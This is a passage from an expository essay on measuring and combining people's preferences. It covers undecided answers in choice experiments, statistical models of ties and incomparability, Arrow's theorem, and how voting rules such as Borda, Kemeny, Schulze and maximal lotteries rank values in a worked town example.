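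In the main sample, 39% of people reported at least one comparison they couldn't make, but these were only about 3% of all comparisons. People took longest over these comparisons, which tended to involve bets that were far apart. If "don't know" meant "too close to call", we would expect the bets to be close together. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the options more complex and ambiguous, the share of people reporting indecision rose to 76%.

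Not knowing the odds explained little of this indecision. Among people who said they were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported indecision, compared with 36% of those who were sure. The share reporting indecision was also the same when the researchers told people the exact probability. So most of the indecision seems to have come from people not knowing how much risk they wanted to take.

The same people also answered the questions without being allowed to skip them or report indifference. They violated transitivity far more often in this version, and the indecision and indifference they had reported could explain about a third of the violations. Nielsen and Rigotti also found that 95% of people reversed at least one clear preference between the two versions. They read this as indecision that people hadn't reported or weren't aware of. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone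 with a 10% chance of reversing each of thirty answers would reverse at least one of them 96% of the time.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports another way to separate the two states, by letting people select several items at once. Selecting both items indicates that either would do, which can't be inferred when someone declines to choose. Models with stable preferences that allowed for ties, gaps or both explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants well.

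### Tossing a coin for a kidney

These experiments all used money or consumer goods, but McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied a moral choice in *Indecision Modeling*. Like Boerstler and colleagues, they had people choose between two kidney patients, here described by age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. In the first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in all fifteen questions, and another 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

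| Group | Patient most people favoured | Other patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | Not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

If people flip the coin because they are indifferent, they should split evenly when forced to choose. Dividing the 275 coin answers equally between the two patients would give the less popular patient 23%, but the group forced to choose picked that patient only 17% of the time. Discarding the coin answers gives 11%, which is too low. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of treating the coin answers.

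If the two groups were alike, and people who chose a patient when the coin was available would have chosen the same one without it, then about 71% of the people who chose the coin would have picked the more popular patient if forced to choose. This rough estimate suggests that many of them were leaning one way.

McElfresh and colleagues describe a clear case of this, in which two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. They may have noticed the difference but thought it too trivial to decide who gets a kidney.

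The study had only one coin option, so it can't distinguish incomparability from indifference in any single answer. It shows only that indifference doesn't explain the answers as a whole.

### Counting indecision as a tie

The simplest way to include "cannot decide" in a statistical model is to treat it as a tie. Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to do this in two well-known ways. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) assume that a person names a winner only if one item seems better by more than some threshold. If vA and vB are the strengths of the two items, then

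P(A) = vA/(vA + θvB) and P(B) = vB/(vB + θvA),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When θ is 1 there are no ties, and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A larger θ means a higher threshold.

In Roger Davidson's model (1970), the probabilities of A, B and a tie are proportional to vA, vB and ν√(vA·vB), where ν sets how common ties are. Ties don't affect the odds between A and B.

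Suppose that 56 of the hundred residents choose equality, 24 choose liberty and 20 can't decide. Those who choose still split 70–30. Davidson's model gives equality 2.33 times the strength of liberty, with ν at 0.55. Rao and Kupper's model gives a ratio of 2.01, with θ at 1.58. For two values of equal strength, Davidson's model predicts that 21% of people would be undecided, and Rao and Kupper's predicts 22%. If one value were nine times as strong as the other, those figures would fall to 14% and 8%.

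In both models, then, indecision is most common when two items have similar scores, and nothing else about the items matters. This is reasonable for choosing between two brands of soap, but it is a poor description of a conflict between two important values. Suppose the town also votes on whether tidy streets matter more than quiet ones:

| Pair | Choose the first | Choose the second | Cannot decide |
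|---|---|---|---|
| Equality or liberty | 48 | 12 | 40 |
| Tidy or quiet streets | 76 | 19 | 5 |

In both pairs, those who choose split 80–20. But if we fit Davidson's model to both pairs with a single ν, it predicts that 25% would be undecided on equality and liberty, with the rest splitting 74–26, and that 20% would be undecided on the streets, with the rest splitting 86–14. The model treats the forty undecided answers as evidence that equality and liberty are close, so it moves their scores together. However, those forty people may have been undecided because both values matter so much to them. Giving each pair its own ν would fix the fit, but the model could no longer predict how many people would be undecided about a new pair.

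In their second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted five explanations of indecision to each of 106 people who had used the coin at least once in forty kidney questions. The explanation that people flip the coin when the patients' scores are close, which has the same formula as Davidson's model, fitted 29 people best. Another, that people flip the coin when both patients have high scores, fitted 22 best. A flexible neural network fitted 30 best, but mostly by memorising their answers, and it predicted new ones badly. These counts are rough because each fit used only twenty answers per person, but they give little support to using one explanation for everyone.

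In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) propose a version of the Bradley–Terry model with separate answers for indifference and incomparability. The model scores each option on several objectives. Incomparability is more likely when the objectives disagree more strongly, and indifference is most likely when the options are about equal on every objective.

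For example, suppose one budget is better than another by 0.1 on equality and worse by 0.1 on liberty. In a second pair of budgets, the differences are 3 and −3. The differences cancel in both pairs, so a model that only adds them up predicts an even split each time. With one plausible choice of settings, the new model gives indifference a probability of 46% and incomparability 20% for the first pair, and 4% and 94% for the second. However, this kind of model is harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that, for any model with the behaviour they want, a standard search is not guaranteed to reach the best-fitting scores.

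### Several utility functions at once

Tie models still give each item one score. In 1962, the game theorist Robert Aumann suggested describing a person with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, each of which scores every option. As Nielsen and Rigotti explain, the person prefers A to B only if every function ranks A above B. If every function scores A and B equally, the person is indifferent. If the functions disagree, the person has no preference.

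Suppose Anna judges budgets by equality and liberty, and thinks equality should get between 40% and 60% of the weight. Budget X scores 8 for equality and 4 for liberty, and budget Y scores 4 and 8.

| Budget | Equality, liberty | Total at 40% weight on equality | Total at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8, 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Y | 4, 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| X, slightly improved | 8.5, 4.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| X, much improved | 9, 5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

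Anna has no preference between X and Y, because Y wins at one end of her range of weights and X wins at the other. The slightly improved X is better than X at every weight but still loses to Y at the 40% end, so she has no preference there either, as in the small-improvement argument. The much improved X beats Y across the whole range, so she prefers it. How much X must improve before she prefers it shows how wide her range is. If she were sure that the weight was between 49% and 51%, raising both of X's scores by a tenth of a point would be enough.

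This representation suits several of the philosophical accounts. On Broome's view, each utility function can be one way of making "better" precise. Truman Bewley's version has one utility function and a set of probabilities, which suits people who know what they want but not how likely it is. A person can also have both a set of utility functions and a set of probabilities.

Preferences of this kind never form a cycle, because if every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function also ranks A above C. Having no preference doesn't carry over this way. Anna has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and a slightly improved version of X, but she prefers the improved X to X. So a researcher can't treat undecided answers as ties and chain them together.

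This also exposes her to a mild version of the money pump. She might swap the improved X for Y, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swap Y for the original X, which is worse than what she started with. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up, but then her choices depend on her past choices as well as the options available.

If a researcher forces Anna to choose between X and Y, she may use one end of her range today and the other end tomorrow. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person in this position will look irrational to a machine that learns from her choices, because she will sometimes reverse them.

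### What forced choice costs a learner

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, used simulations to estimate the loss from forced choice. Each simulated person chooses between candidates for a benefit and gives a weight to each of five features. For each pair of candidates, the model calculates the total of the weighted differences, regardless of which candidate they favour, and the net difference, which subtracts those favouring one candidate from those favouring the other. A person is indifferent if the total is small, and in conflict if the total is large enough but the net difference is a small fraction of it.

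Suppose two features each have half the weight. If one favours the first candidate by 0.8 and the other favours the second by 0.7, the total is 0.75 and the net figure is 0.05. With both thresholds at 0.25, as in the first set of simulations, this is a conflict. If the differences are instead 0.1 and 0.05, the total is 0.075, so the person is indifferent. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the net figure, so both choices come out as nearly even.

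Flanigan and Si then forced the simulated people to answer even when undecided, and varied how they did so. The learner always assumed the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and its estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The table shows how much worse its choices were than the best available ones, as a share of the gap between the best and worst choices.

| What people did when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
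|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by the most important feature that favoured one candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forcing people to answer did little to worsen choices in typical cases. It matters much more if the researcher wants to know how important each feature is to someone, or if a single bad decision would be serious.

People sometimes fall back on one feature. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that eight participants interviewed about kidney cases said a single important feature had decided a choice. One described being "in a spot of indecisiveness" and then chose based on the years of life each patient would gain. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 interview transcripts, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was difficult.

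Psychologists have also found that people's preferences depend on whether they choose between two options directly or state what change would make the options equally good. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) gives the example of two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. The psychologists expected people to give pollution more weight when choosing directly.

In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided. With the thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports brought its total error across the five weights below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a learner whose simulated people had to choose and did so following the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A learner that discarded the undecided answers did worst, with an error of 0.34.

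Undecided answers help because they can narrow down a person's weights more than choices do. If Anna prefers budget X to budget Y, the learner knows only that her weight on equality is above some threshold. If she is undecided, the learner knows that her weight is near that threshold, which rules out much higher weights as well as much lower ones.

Separate answers for conflict and indifference added almost nothing, so a single "cannot decide" option in a questionnaire may be enough for estimating weights. It wouldn't be enough for a researcher who needs to know whether the person would accept a coin toss.

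The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, and the learner picked its questions to be as informative as possible. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may save effort by saying they can't decide, and that the benefit of allowing that answer may be smaller when the questions are random. Forcing a choice also worked better than allowing that answer in their most extreme simulations, where people were undecided about nearly everything.

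### Reasons to force an answer

Letting people decline to choose can hide preferences they do have. If roughly seven in ten coin answers in the kidney study concealed a lean towards the more popular patient, a survey with a coin option misses information that a forced choice would have captured. These preferences may not be missing at random, because people who would otherwise skip a question for fear of disapproval can say they can't decide instead.

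Forced choice also seems to distort answers little when the options are simple. In Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment, participants could make about 97% of the comparisons, and the researchers conclude that forced choices are likely to reflect people's tastes fairly well in such cases. Questions about values are rarely that simple, so the kidney study's 30% is probably a better guide to them.

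Another argument for forcing a choice is that many decisions can't wait. A kidney has to go to someone, and a council has to pass some budget. A person's forced answer at least shows which option she would choose, although a lottery might reflect her view better.

Researchers can get most of the benefits of both methods by first offering "cannot decide" and then asking anyone who picks it which way she would lean if she had to choose. For important pairs, they can also improve one option slightly and ask again, to see whether she was only indifferent. The forced choice shouldn't simply replace the "cannot decide" answer. With the two drinkers, most people would choose to flip a coin but, if pressed, would favour the patient who has three drinks a week. Whoever uses these answers to allocate kidneys has to decide whether to act on a preference that people would rather not act on themselves.

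## How should many people's judgements be combined?

In the invented town, 70 of the hundred residents prefer equality to liberty, 60 prefer liberty to security and 55 prefer security to equality. If the council wants to put one value first in its budget, it can't simply follow the majority, because a majority objects to every choice. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. His version needs only three people:

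- one ranks equality first, liberty second and security third;
- one ranks liberty first, security second and equality third;
- one ranks security first, equality second and liberty third.

Suppose three people each have a consistent ranking of equality, liberty and security. Two of them may prefer equality to liberty, two liberty to security, and two security to equality. The group's majority preferences then form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

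Voting methods can also combine criteria instead of people's judgements. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares three language models on a logic test and treats accuracy, speed and brevity as the voters. GPT-4 was the most accurate, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the briefest, and the three pairwise majorities formed a cycle. The test was one of 57 subjects in a larger benchmark, 51 of which had a cycle of this kind.

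Cycles seem to be rare in large elections. An item that beats every other item in a majority vote is called a Condorcet winner. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) reports that only 3 of 822 political elections in two databases lacked a Condorcet winner, compared with 21% and 27% of the polls in two online collections. These polls had about 9 and 27 voters on average, so tied votes probably explain some of the difference. We can't tell from elections between candidates how often majorities would form a cycle over values.

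### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose at least two people rank at least three items. No rule for combining their rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is itself a complete and transitive ranking.
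- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else thinks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.

Independence requires the rule to settle equality against liberty without using anyone's opinion of security, and likewise for the other pairs. Two of Condorcet's three people disagree with the third on each pair, so a rule that always sides with the majority produces a cycle. Arrow proved that no other way of settling pairs separately avoids this problem, unless one person decides everything.

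Every rule therefore violates at least one condition. Pairwise majority voting violates social ordering, letting Anna decide violates non-dictatorship, and most well-known rules violate independence, which Gordienko and colleagues call the most demanding condition.

They also give a real example, in which they ranked fifteen language models by their average position on accuracy, speed and brevity, a method equivalent to the Borda count. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added a sixteenth model, Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude-3-Opus. Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, although neither model had changed. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

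### Six rules on the same data

Copeland's rule counts the majorities each value wins and loses. Equality, liberty and security each win one and lose one, so the result is a three-way tie.

The Borda count gives a value one point each time a resident prefers it to another value. Equality gets 115 points (1.15 per resident), security 95 (0.95) and liberty 90 (0.90), so the count ranks them in that order. These points are the same win totals used to fit the Bradley–Terry scores.

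Kemeny's rule compares whole orderings and chooses the one that agrees with the most individual answers. The residents gave 300 answers in total.

| Ordering | Answers it agrees with |
|---|---|
| Equality, liberty, security | 70 + 60 + 45 = 175 |
| Security, equality, liberty | 55 + 70 + 40 = 165 |
| Equality, security, liberty | 45 + 70 + 40 = 155 |
| Liberty, security, equality | 60 + 55 + 30 = 145 |
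| Liberty, equality, security | 30 + 60 + 45 = 135 |
| Security, liberty, equality | 40 + 55 + 30 = 125 |

Ranked pairs, a rule proposed by Nicolaus Tideman, takes the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. Here the majority margins, in percentage points, are 40 for equality over liberty, 20 for liberty over security and 10 for security over equality. The rule accepts the first two and rejects the third, so the final ranking is equality, liberty, security.

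Markus Schulze's rule ranks values by chains of majorities, where a chain's strength is the smallest majority in it. The chain from equality to security through liberty has majorities of 40 and 20, so its strength is 20. The only chain from security to equality is the direct majority of 10, so equality ranks above security. By the same method, equality beats liberty by 40 to 10 and liberty beats security by 20 to 10. The order is again equality, liberty, security.

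A maximal lottery gives each value a probability of being chosen, set so that no single value would beat the lottery on average. When three values form a cycle, each value's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Those margins are 20 for equality, 10 for liberty and 40 for security, so their probabilities are 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7.

To check, suppose someone proposes replacing the lottery with equality. The lottery picks liberty with probability 1/7, in which case equality wins by 40 points, and security with probability 4/7, in which case equality loses by 10 points. These cancel exactly, so on average the proposal has no majority support. The same is true of proposals to replace the lottery with liberty or security.

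| Rule | Result | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Three-way tie | Independence |
| Borda | Equality, security, liberty | Independence |
| Kemeny | Equality, liberty, security | Independence |
| Ranked pairs | Equality, liberty, security | Independence |
| Schulze | Equality, liberty, security | Independence |
| Maximal lottery | Equality 2/7, liberty 1/7, security 4/7 | Social ordering |

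One change to the example shows that the first five rules violate independence. Suppose every resident moves liberty to the bottom of their ranking but keeps equality and security in the same order. Security now beats liberty by 100 to 0 and equality by 55 to 45, so all five rules put security first. Before the change, four of them put equality above security and Copeland's rule tied them.

### Why the rules disagree

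All six rules need only the majority margins. Ding and colleagues ask what principle could justify ignoring everything else in people's rankings. They prove that, when everyone ranks every item, a rule depends only on the margins if and only if it has two properties:

- If two people both rank A immediately above B, it makes no difference to the result which of them switches the two.
- Adding two people with exactly opposite rankings never changes the result.

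Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the item that the fewest voters rank first. Under this rule, whether a switch in rankings changes the winner can depend on who makes it. Ding and colleagues describe an election between a Democrat, a moderate Republican and a more extreme Republican, which the extreme Republican wins. The result stays the same if 3% of voters, all Democrats, move the moderate above the extremist into second place. But if the same switch is made by 3% of voters who had ranked the extremist first, the moderate wins.

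Instant-runoff voting depends on more than the margins, so a survey of pairs may not contain enough information to apply it. Among the hundred transitive residents described earlier, liberty has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and security then beats equality by 55 to 45. But the same survey results could come from 30 people who rank equality, liberty, security; 25 who rank security, equality, liberty; 30 who rank liberty, security, equality; and 15 who rank equality, security, liberty. With these rankings, security is eliminated first, and equality beats liberty by 70 to 30.

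The second property is open to dispute. If one person ranks equality, liberty, security and another ranks the reverse, they disagree about every pair, so it seems reasonable that they cancel out. But we could also see liberty as a compromise that neither person ranks last, so adding both rankings should help liberty. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this alternative and don't claim a decisive argument against it.

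The rules differ in how they use the margins. Copeland's rule counts only which value won each comparison, so a majority of 55 counts as much as one of 70. The Borda count adds up the votes a value receives across all its comparisons, so a large win can make up for a narrow defeat. Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé (2026), in *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking*, describe Farkas and Nitzan's result that the Borda winner is the item that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent items in people's rankings to become everyone's first choice. In the town, equality needs 85 swaps, security 105 and liberty 110.

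Suzuki and colleagues also cite a 1974 proof by the mathematician Peyton Young that the Borda count is the only rule with these four properties. It treats all items alike, and with only one voter it follows that voter's preference. If voters are evenly split on every pair, all the items tie. If two separate groups both choose an item, it also wins when they vote together. This last property is attractive for a survey in several districts, because combining the districts can't overturn a result they all share.

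The drawback of the Borda count is that it can overrule a majority. Suppose 51 people rank equality, liberty, security and 49 rank liberty, security, equality. A majority prefers equality to both other values, but liberty wins by 149 points to 102. Those who favour compromise may think this is the right result, since nobody puts liberty last, but those who favour majority rule will object that 51 of the 100 people prefer equality.

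Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule always put a Condorcet winner first. If there is a cycle of three, they break it by overriding the smallest majority, which here is the 55 who prefer security to equality. With more items, the three rules can disagree. The maximal lottery also always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one, but in a cycle it doesn't override any majority with certainty. Here it gives security the highest probability because security is the only value that beats equality, which is otherwise the strongest.

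In the town, the four rules that produce a strict order all put equality first and differ only over liberty and security. They disagree because of the cyclic part of the data, which HodgeRank separates from the scores. Adding ten people to each majority around the cycle would give every value ten more wins and ten more defeats, so the gaps between the Borda totals would not change. Without the cyclic part, security would narrowly beat liberty, and Kemeny's rule would give the same order as Borda.

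### The most likely true order

Young also gave an argument for Kemeny's rule, based on an idea of Condorcet's. Suppose there is a correct order of the items, and each person judges each pair independently, with the same probability p of being right. Kemeny's rule picks the order that agrees with the most answers. If p is more than one half, this is also the order that makes the observed answers most probable.

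In the example, Kemeny's order (equality, liberty, security) agrees with 175 of the 300 answers, so the best estimate of p is 175/300, or about 0.583. The runner-up agrees with ten fewer. Each of those ten answers multiplies the odds in favour of Kemeny's order by 0.583/0.417, or 1.4, which makes it about 29 times as likely as the runner-up.

However, this model describes the town badly. It predicts that 58% will give the "right" answer on every pair, but 70% put equality above liberty and only 45% put it above security. If the model were true, misses this large would occur by chance in fewer than one survey in 600. The factor of 29 shows which of the six orders fits best, assuming that one of them is true and that people's errors have this simple form.

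The result also depends on whether we want the whole order or only the top item. If p is only slightly above one half, the Borda winner is the item most likely to be first in the true order, and it may differ from the first item in Kemeny's order. In the town, both methods put equality first.

The argument makes sense when people are estimating facts. If a hundred people compare the populations of three cities, there is a correct order, and people who disagree with it are mistaken. It is much less clear that the thirty residents who prefer liberty to equality are making a mistake. Some philosophers think there are moral facts that people can get wrong. On that view, a majority's answer might be evidence of the truth, if people are right more often than not and don't share the same biases. If there are no such facts, or if residents are only reporting what matters to them, there is no correct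 order to estimate. We can still choose Kemeny's rule on grounds of fairness or compromise, because the order it produces disagrees with as few answers as possible.

### Computing Kemeny's ranking

Three items have six possible orders, which we can check by hand, but ten items have 3.6 million and twenty have more than two quintillion. Finding Kemeny's order is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Dynamic programming, which builds the order up from the best orders of smaller sets, needs about n × 2ⁿ steps. A laptop can handle the roughly 21 million steps needed for twenty values, but the method is impractical for hundreds of outcomes.

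*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives a fast exact method for one special case of a weighted version of the problem. In this version, each percentage is treated as the probability that one item belongs above another, and the best order is the one with the largest product of probabilities. For equality, liberty, security the product is 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.189. For security, equality, liberty it is 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.154. The best order is the same as before, but it is now only 1.2 times as likely as the runner-up, because the survey is treated as three uncertain comparisons and not as 300 separate answers.

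The method works if each item can have an arrow on a flat surface such that the log-odds for every pair equal the signed area of the parallelogram between the two arrows. The Bradley–Terry model always meets this condition, and so does any set of three items, even with a cycle. The method then has three steps:

1. Add a closing arrow that brings the sum of all the arrows back to zero.
2. Sort the arrows by direction.
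3. Start from the closing arrow and read off the items anticlockwise.

For the town, one suitable set of arrows has equality pointing at 90 degrees, liberty at 180 and security at 293, with the closing arrow at 321. Reading anticlockwise from the closing arrow gives the order equality, liberty, security.

Real data with more items rarely fit the condition exactly. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 3,600 sets of comparisons in which AI systems judged the answers of seven other AI systems. The best-fitting arrows accounted for 89% of the squared log-odds. In the sets that contained a cycle, the method's shortfall from the best possible order was 44% smaller than the Borda count's. That comparison favours the new method, since the Borda count doesn't aim to maximise this product. The method also provides a guarantee, which is more useful to a cautious researcher. If the absolute errors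 left over by the arrows add up to less than the gap in log-likelihood between the best order and the runner-up, the order is certainly the best one for the original data.

### Preferences that cannot form a cycle

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real groups may never produce some of them. Suppose residents choose between low, medium and high taxes. Someone who likes low taxes best will probably put medium second, and so will someone who likes high taxes best. Preferences like these are called single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is in either direction from their favourite.

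The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities can't form a cycle when everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite wins. For three options, the condition means that there is an option nobody ranks last.

Group-separable preferences also rule out cycles. With three values, this condition means that one value is never in the middle of anyone's ranking. For example, each person might rank security either first or last.

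The town meets neither condition. In the transitive population described earlier, 25 residents put equality last, 35 put liberty last and 40 put security last, and at least 25 put each value in the middle. This isn't surprising, because equality, liberty and security have no obvious order along a line. Policies that differ in one respect, such as the amount spent on police, more plausibly have such an order, so a council might avoid a cycle by asking about those.

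Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of language models and measures, and in 1,426 of them (41%) the benchmark rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. But each combination had only three to six measures acting as voters, and a few rankings are much more likely to be single-peaked along the same line than a hundred are. In a large population, a few unusual people will almost always break the strict condition, but they usually aren't enough to create a cycle.

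### Incomplete rankings

People often rank only some of the items. Suppose the town also considers tradition, and residents can rank as many values as they like. Thirty put tradition above equality, ten put equality above tradition, and the other sixty rank equality but leave tradition out. If leaving a value out means putting it last, equality beats tradition by 70 to 30. If it means the person hasn't compared the two, tradition wins by 30 to 10.

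How to interpret a value missing from someone's ranking depends on what the researcher showed and told them. If the form listed tradition and asked residents to rank every value that matters to them, a resident who left it out probably ranks it low. If their form didn't list tradition, we can't infer anything from its absence. A researcher who doesn't know which of these happened should report the results under both interpretations.

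Rules that are equivalent for complete rankings may differ when some answers are missing, even if it is clear what a blank means. The minimax rule chooses the item whose worst defeat is smallest. We can measure a defeat by its margin or by the number of people on the winning side. These measures always agree on which defeat is smaller when everyone answers, but they can disagree when some people don't. For example, a defeat by 30 to 25 has a smaller margin than one by 28 to 10, but more winning votes.

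Ding and colleagues show that, under the minimax rule, the choice between margins and winning votes would have changed the winner of a 2007 Glasgow City Council election. In two collections of online polls, the two versions gave different results in 3% and 9% of the polls without a Condorcet winner. Ding and colleagues favour margins, partly because adding a voter who ranks the winner first can make that winner lose under winning votes but not under margins. However, margins treat a resident who finds two values equally good the same as one who finds them incomparable, because neither answer counts towards either value.

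Another approach is to consider every way of filling in the missing answers. A possible winner is an item that would win in at least one of these cases, and a necessary winner is one that would win in all of them. Suppose that, in the original three-value survey, 47 residents chose security over equality, 41 chose equality over security, and 12 skipped the question, while the other two results stay the same.

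To test whether equality is a necessary winner, we give all twelve missing answers to security. Equality then has 70 + 41 = 111 Borda points, security has 40 + 59 = 99 and liberty has 90, so equality wins however the twelve would have answered. It is also the necessary winner under Kemeny's rule, where the best order with equality first would agree with 171 answers and the best order with another value first would agree with 169.

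Under Copeland's rule, the result is a three-way tie if at least four of the twelve people whose answers are missing prefer security, and equality wins outright if at most two do. The researcher therefore needs to contact the twelve again only if the council plans to use a rule for which their answers could change the result.

### Strength of preference

None of the rules so far accounts for how much people care. If the 45 residents who prefer equality to security feel strongly, and the 55 who prefer security hardly care, the council may want to give more weight to the 45.

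One objection is that nobody can compare the strength of one person's feelings with another's. Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as Ding and colleagues note. Ratings don't solve this, because some people use more of the scale than others. We could rescale the ratings so that each person's lowest-rated value scores 0 and their highest-rated scores 10, but then someone who doesn't care much about anything would count as much as someone who cares deeply.

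We can sometimes compare how much different people have at stake. Most of us are confident that a person who will lose her home has more at stake than one who will have a longer walk to work. This is much harder with abstract values, where the only evidence is what people say about themselves. Asking people how strong their preferences are also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

If we could compare the strength of different people's preferences, Arrow's problem would largely disappear, because his theorem is about rules that use only rankings. A rule that adds up comparable scores produces a transitive order, has no dictator, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two values, such as equality and security, using only people's scores for those two.

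Treating all preferences equally, whatever their strength, is also a choice. Ding and colleagues argue that it is fair when we have no information about systematic differences in strength. They accept that it may be unfair if, for instance, people care much more about their first choice than about the order of the rest, or rank their lower choices at random.

### Combining whole value systems

Graded answers, such as "I prefer equality to security to degree 0.9", contain some information about strength. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, propose a method for combining them called ℓp regression. For each pair of values, the group's degree is the number s that minimises

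Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − s|^p,

where xᵢ is person i's degree and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. The larger p is, the more the result depends on the people who disagree with it most.

Suppose 55 residents slightly prefer security to equality, so their degree of preference for equality over security is 0.4, and 45 strongly prefer equality, with a degree of 0.9.

- If p is 1, the result is the median, 0.4, which favours security.
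- If p is 2, it is the mean, 0.625, which favours equality.
- As p goes to infinity, it becomes the midpoint between the two most extreme answers, 0.65.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first of these utilitarian, because it minimises the total disagreement, and the last egalitarian, because it minimises the largest individual disagreement. The first label is somewhat misleading, because utilitarians usually want strong preferences to count for more, yet the median would still be 0.4 if the 45 changed their degree from 0.9 to 0.6. The egalitarian version is too sensitive to extreme answers, so one resident who exaggerates can shift the result for everybody.

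Lera-Leri and colleagues define a value system as including both preferences between values and judgements about how far particular actions promote or undermine each value. Two people might agree that respect matters most but disagree about what shows respect at a funeral. The method combines these judgements separately from the preferences, using the same formula for both.

They tried it on 34 countries in the European Values Study, with religiosity and permissiveness as the two values. Each country's degree of preference for religiosity was the share of its people who said religion was important in their lives, with numbers above 0.5 favouring religiosity. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to more values of p in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*.

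| p | All countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the result switches from permissiveness to religiosity between p = 2 and p = 3. At p = ∞ the weights make no difference, and the result is 0.58, halfway between the highest degree (Georgia, 0.94) and the lowest (the Czech Republic, 0.22).

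Seventeen countries are above 0.5 and seventeen are below, so every number from 0.48 to 0.51 minimises the total disagreement as well as 0.504 does, and the result could just as well have favoured permissiveness. The study also uses the share of a population as a degree of preference, but a country where 60% of people consider religion important may contain no one with a mild preference for it. The researchers present the study as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about Europe.

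Lera-Leri and colleagues also applied the method to the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, using estimated rankings of five values for 795 people. This time they combined each value's position in the rankings.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
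| Infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian result is a five-way tie, which gives the municipality no guidance. The method did even worse with the yes-or-no estimates of whether each value was relevant to each policy. With p = 1, the combined estimates made no value relevant to any policy, because no value had a majority for any of them. With p = ∞, they made every value half relevant to every policy.

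The method does not avoid Condorcet's paradox either. If we apply it to the town's forced choices one pair at a time, p = 1 gives the three majority answers and p = 2 gives 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, which form the same cycle. Combining the values' positions in each resident's ranking avoids the cycle, but if all the residents have transitive preferences, each value's median position is second, so p = 1 gives a three-way tie, while p = 2 gives the Borda order.

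To help people choose p, Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest plotting how far the result for each p is from the two extremes and finding the value where the distances are equal. That value was near 3 for the consultation and between 2 and 3 for the European data. Because this value depends on the data, a council that fixes p in advance as its ethical principle can't expect it to mean the same thing in every survey.

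### Several agreements instead of one

A single result may represent nobody. If half a town gives equality a degree of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the mean is 0.5, a view that no resident holds. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, therefore describe a society by several value systems and assign each person to one of them. They learn the systems from people's pairwise comparisons, and judge the result by two measures:

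- Representativeness is the average share of a person's answers that match the value system of their group.
- Conciseness is how often the two most similar value systems disagree about a pair.
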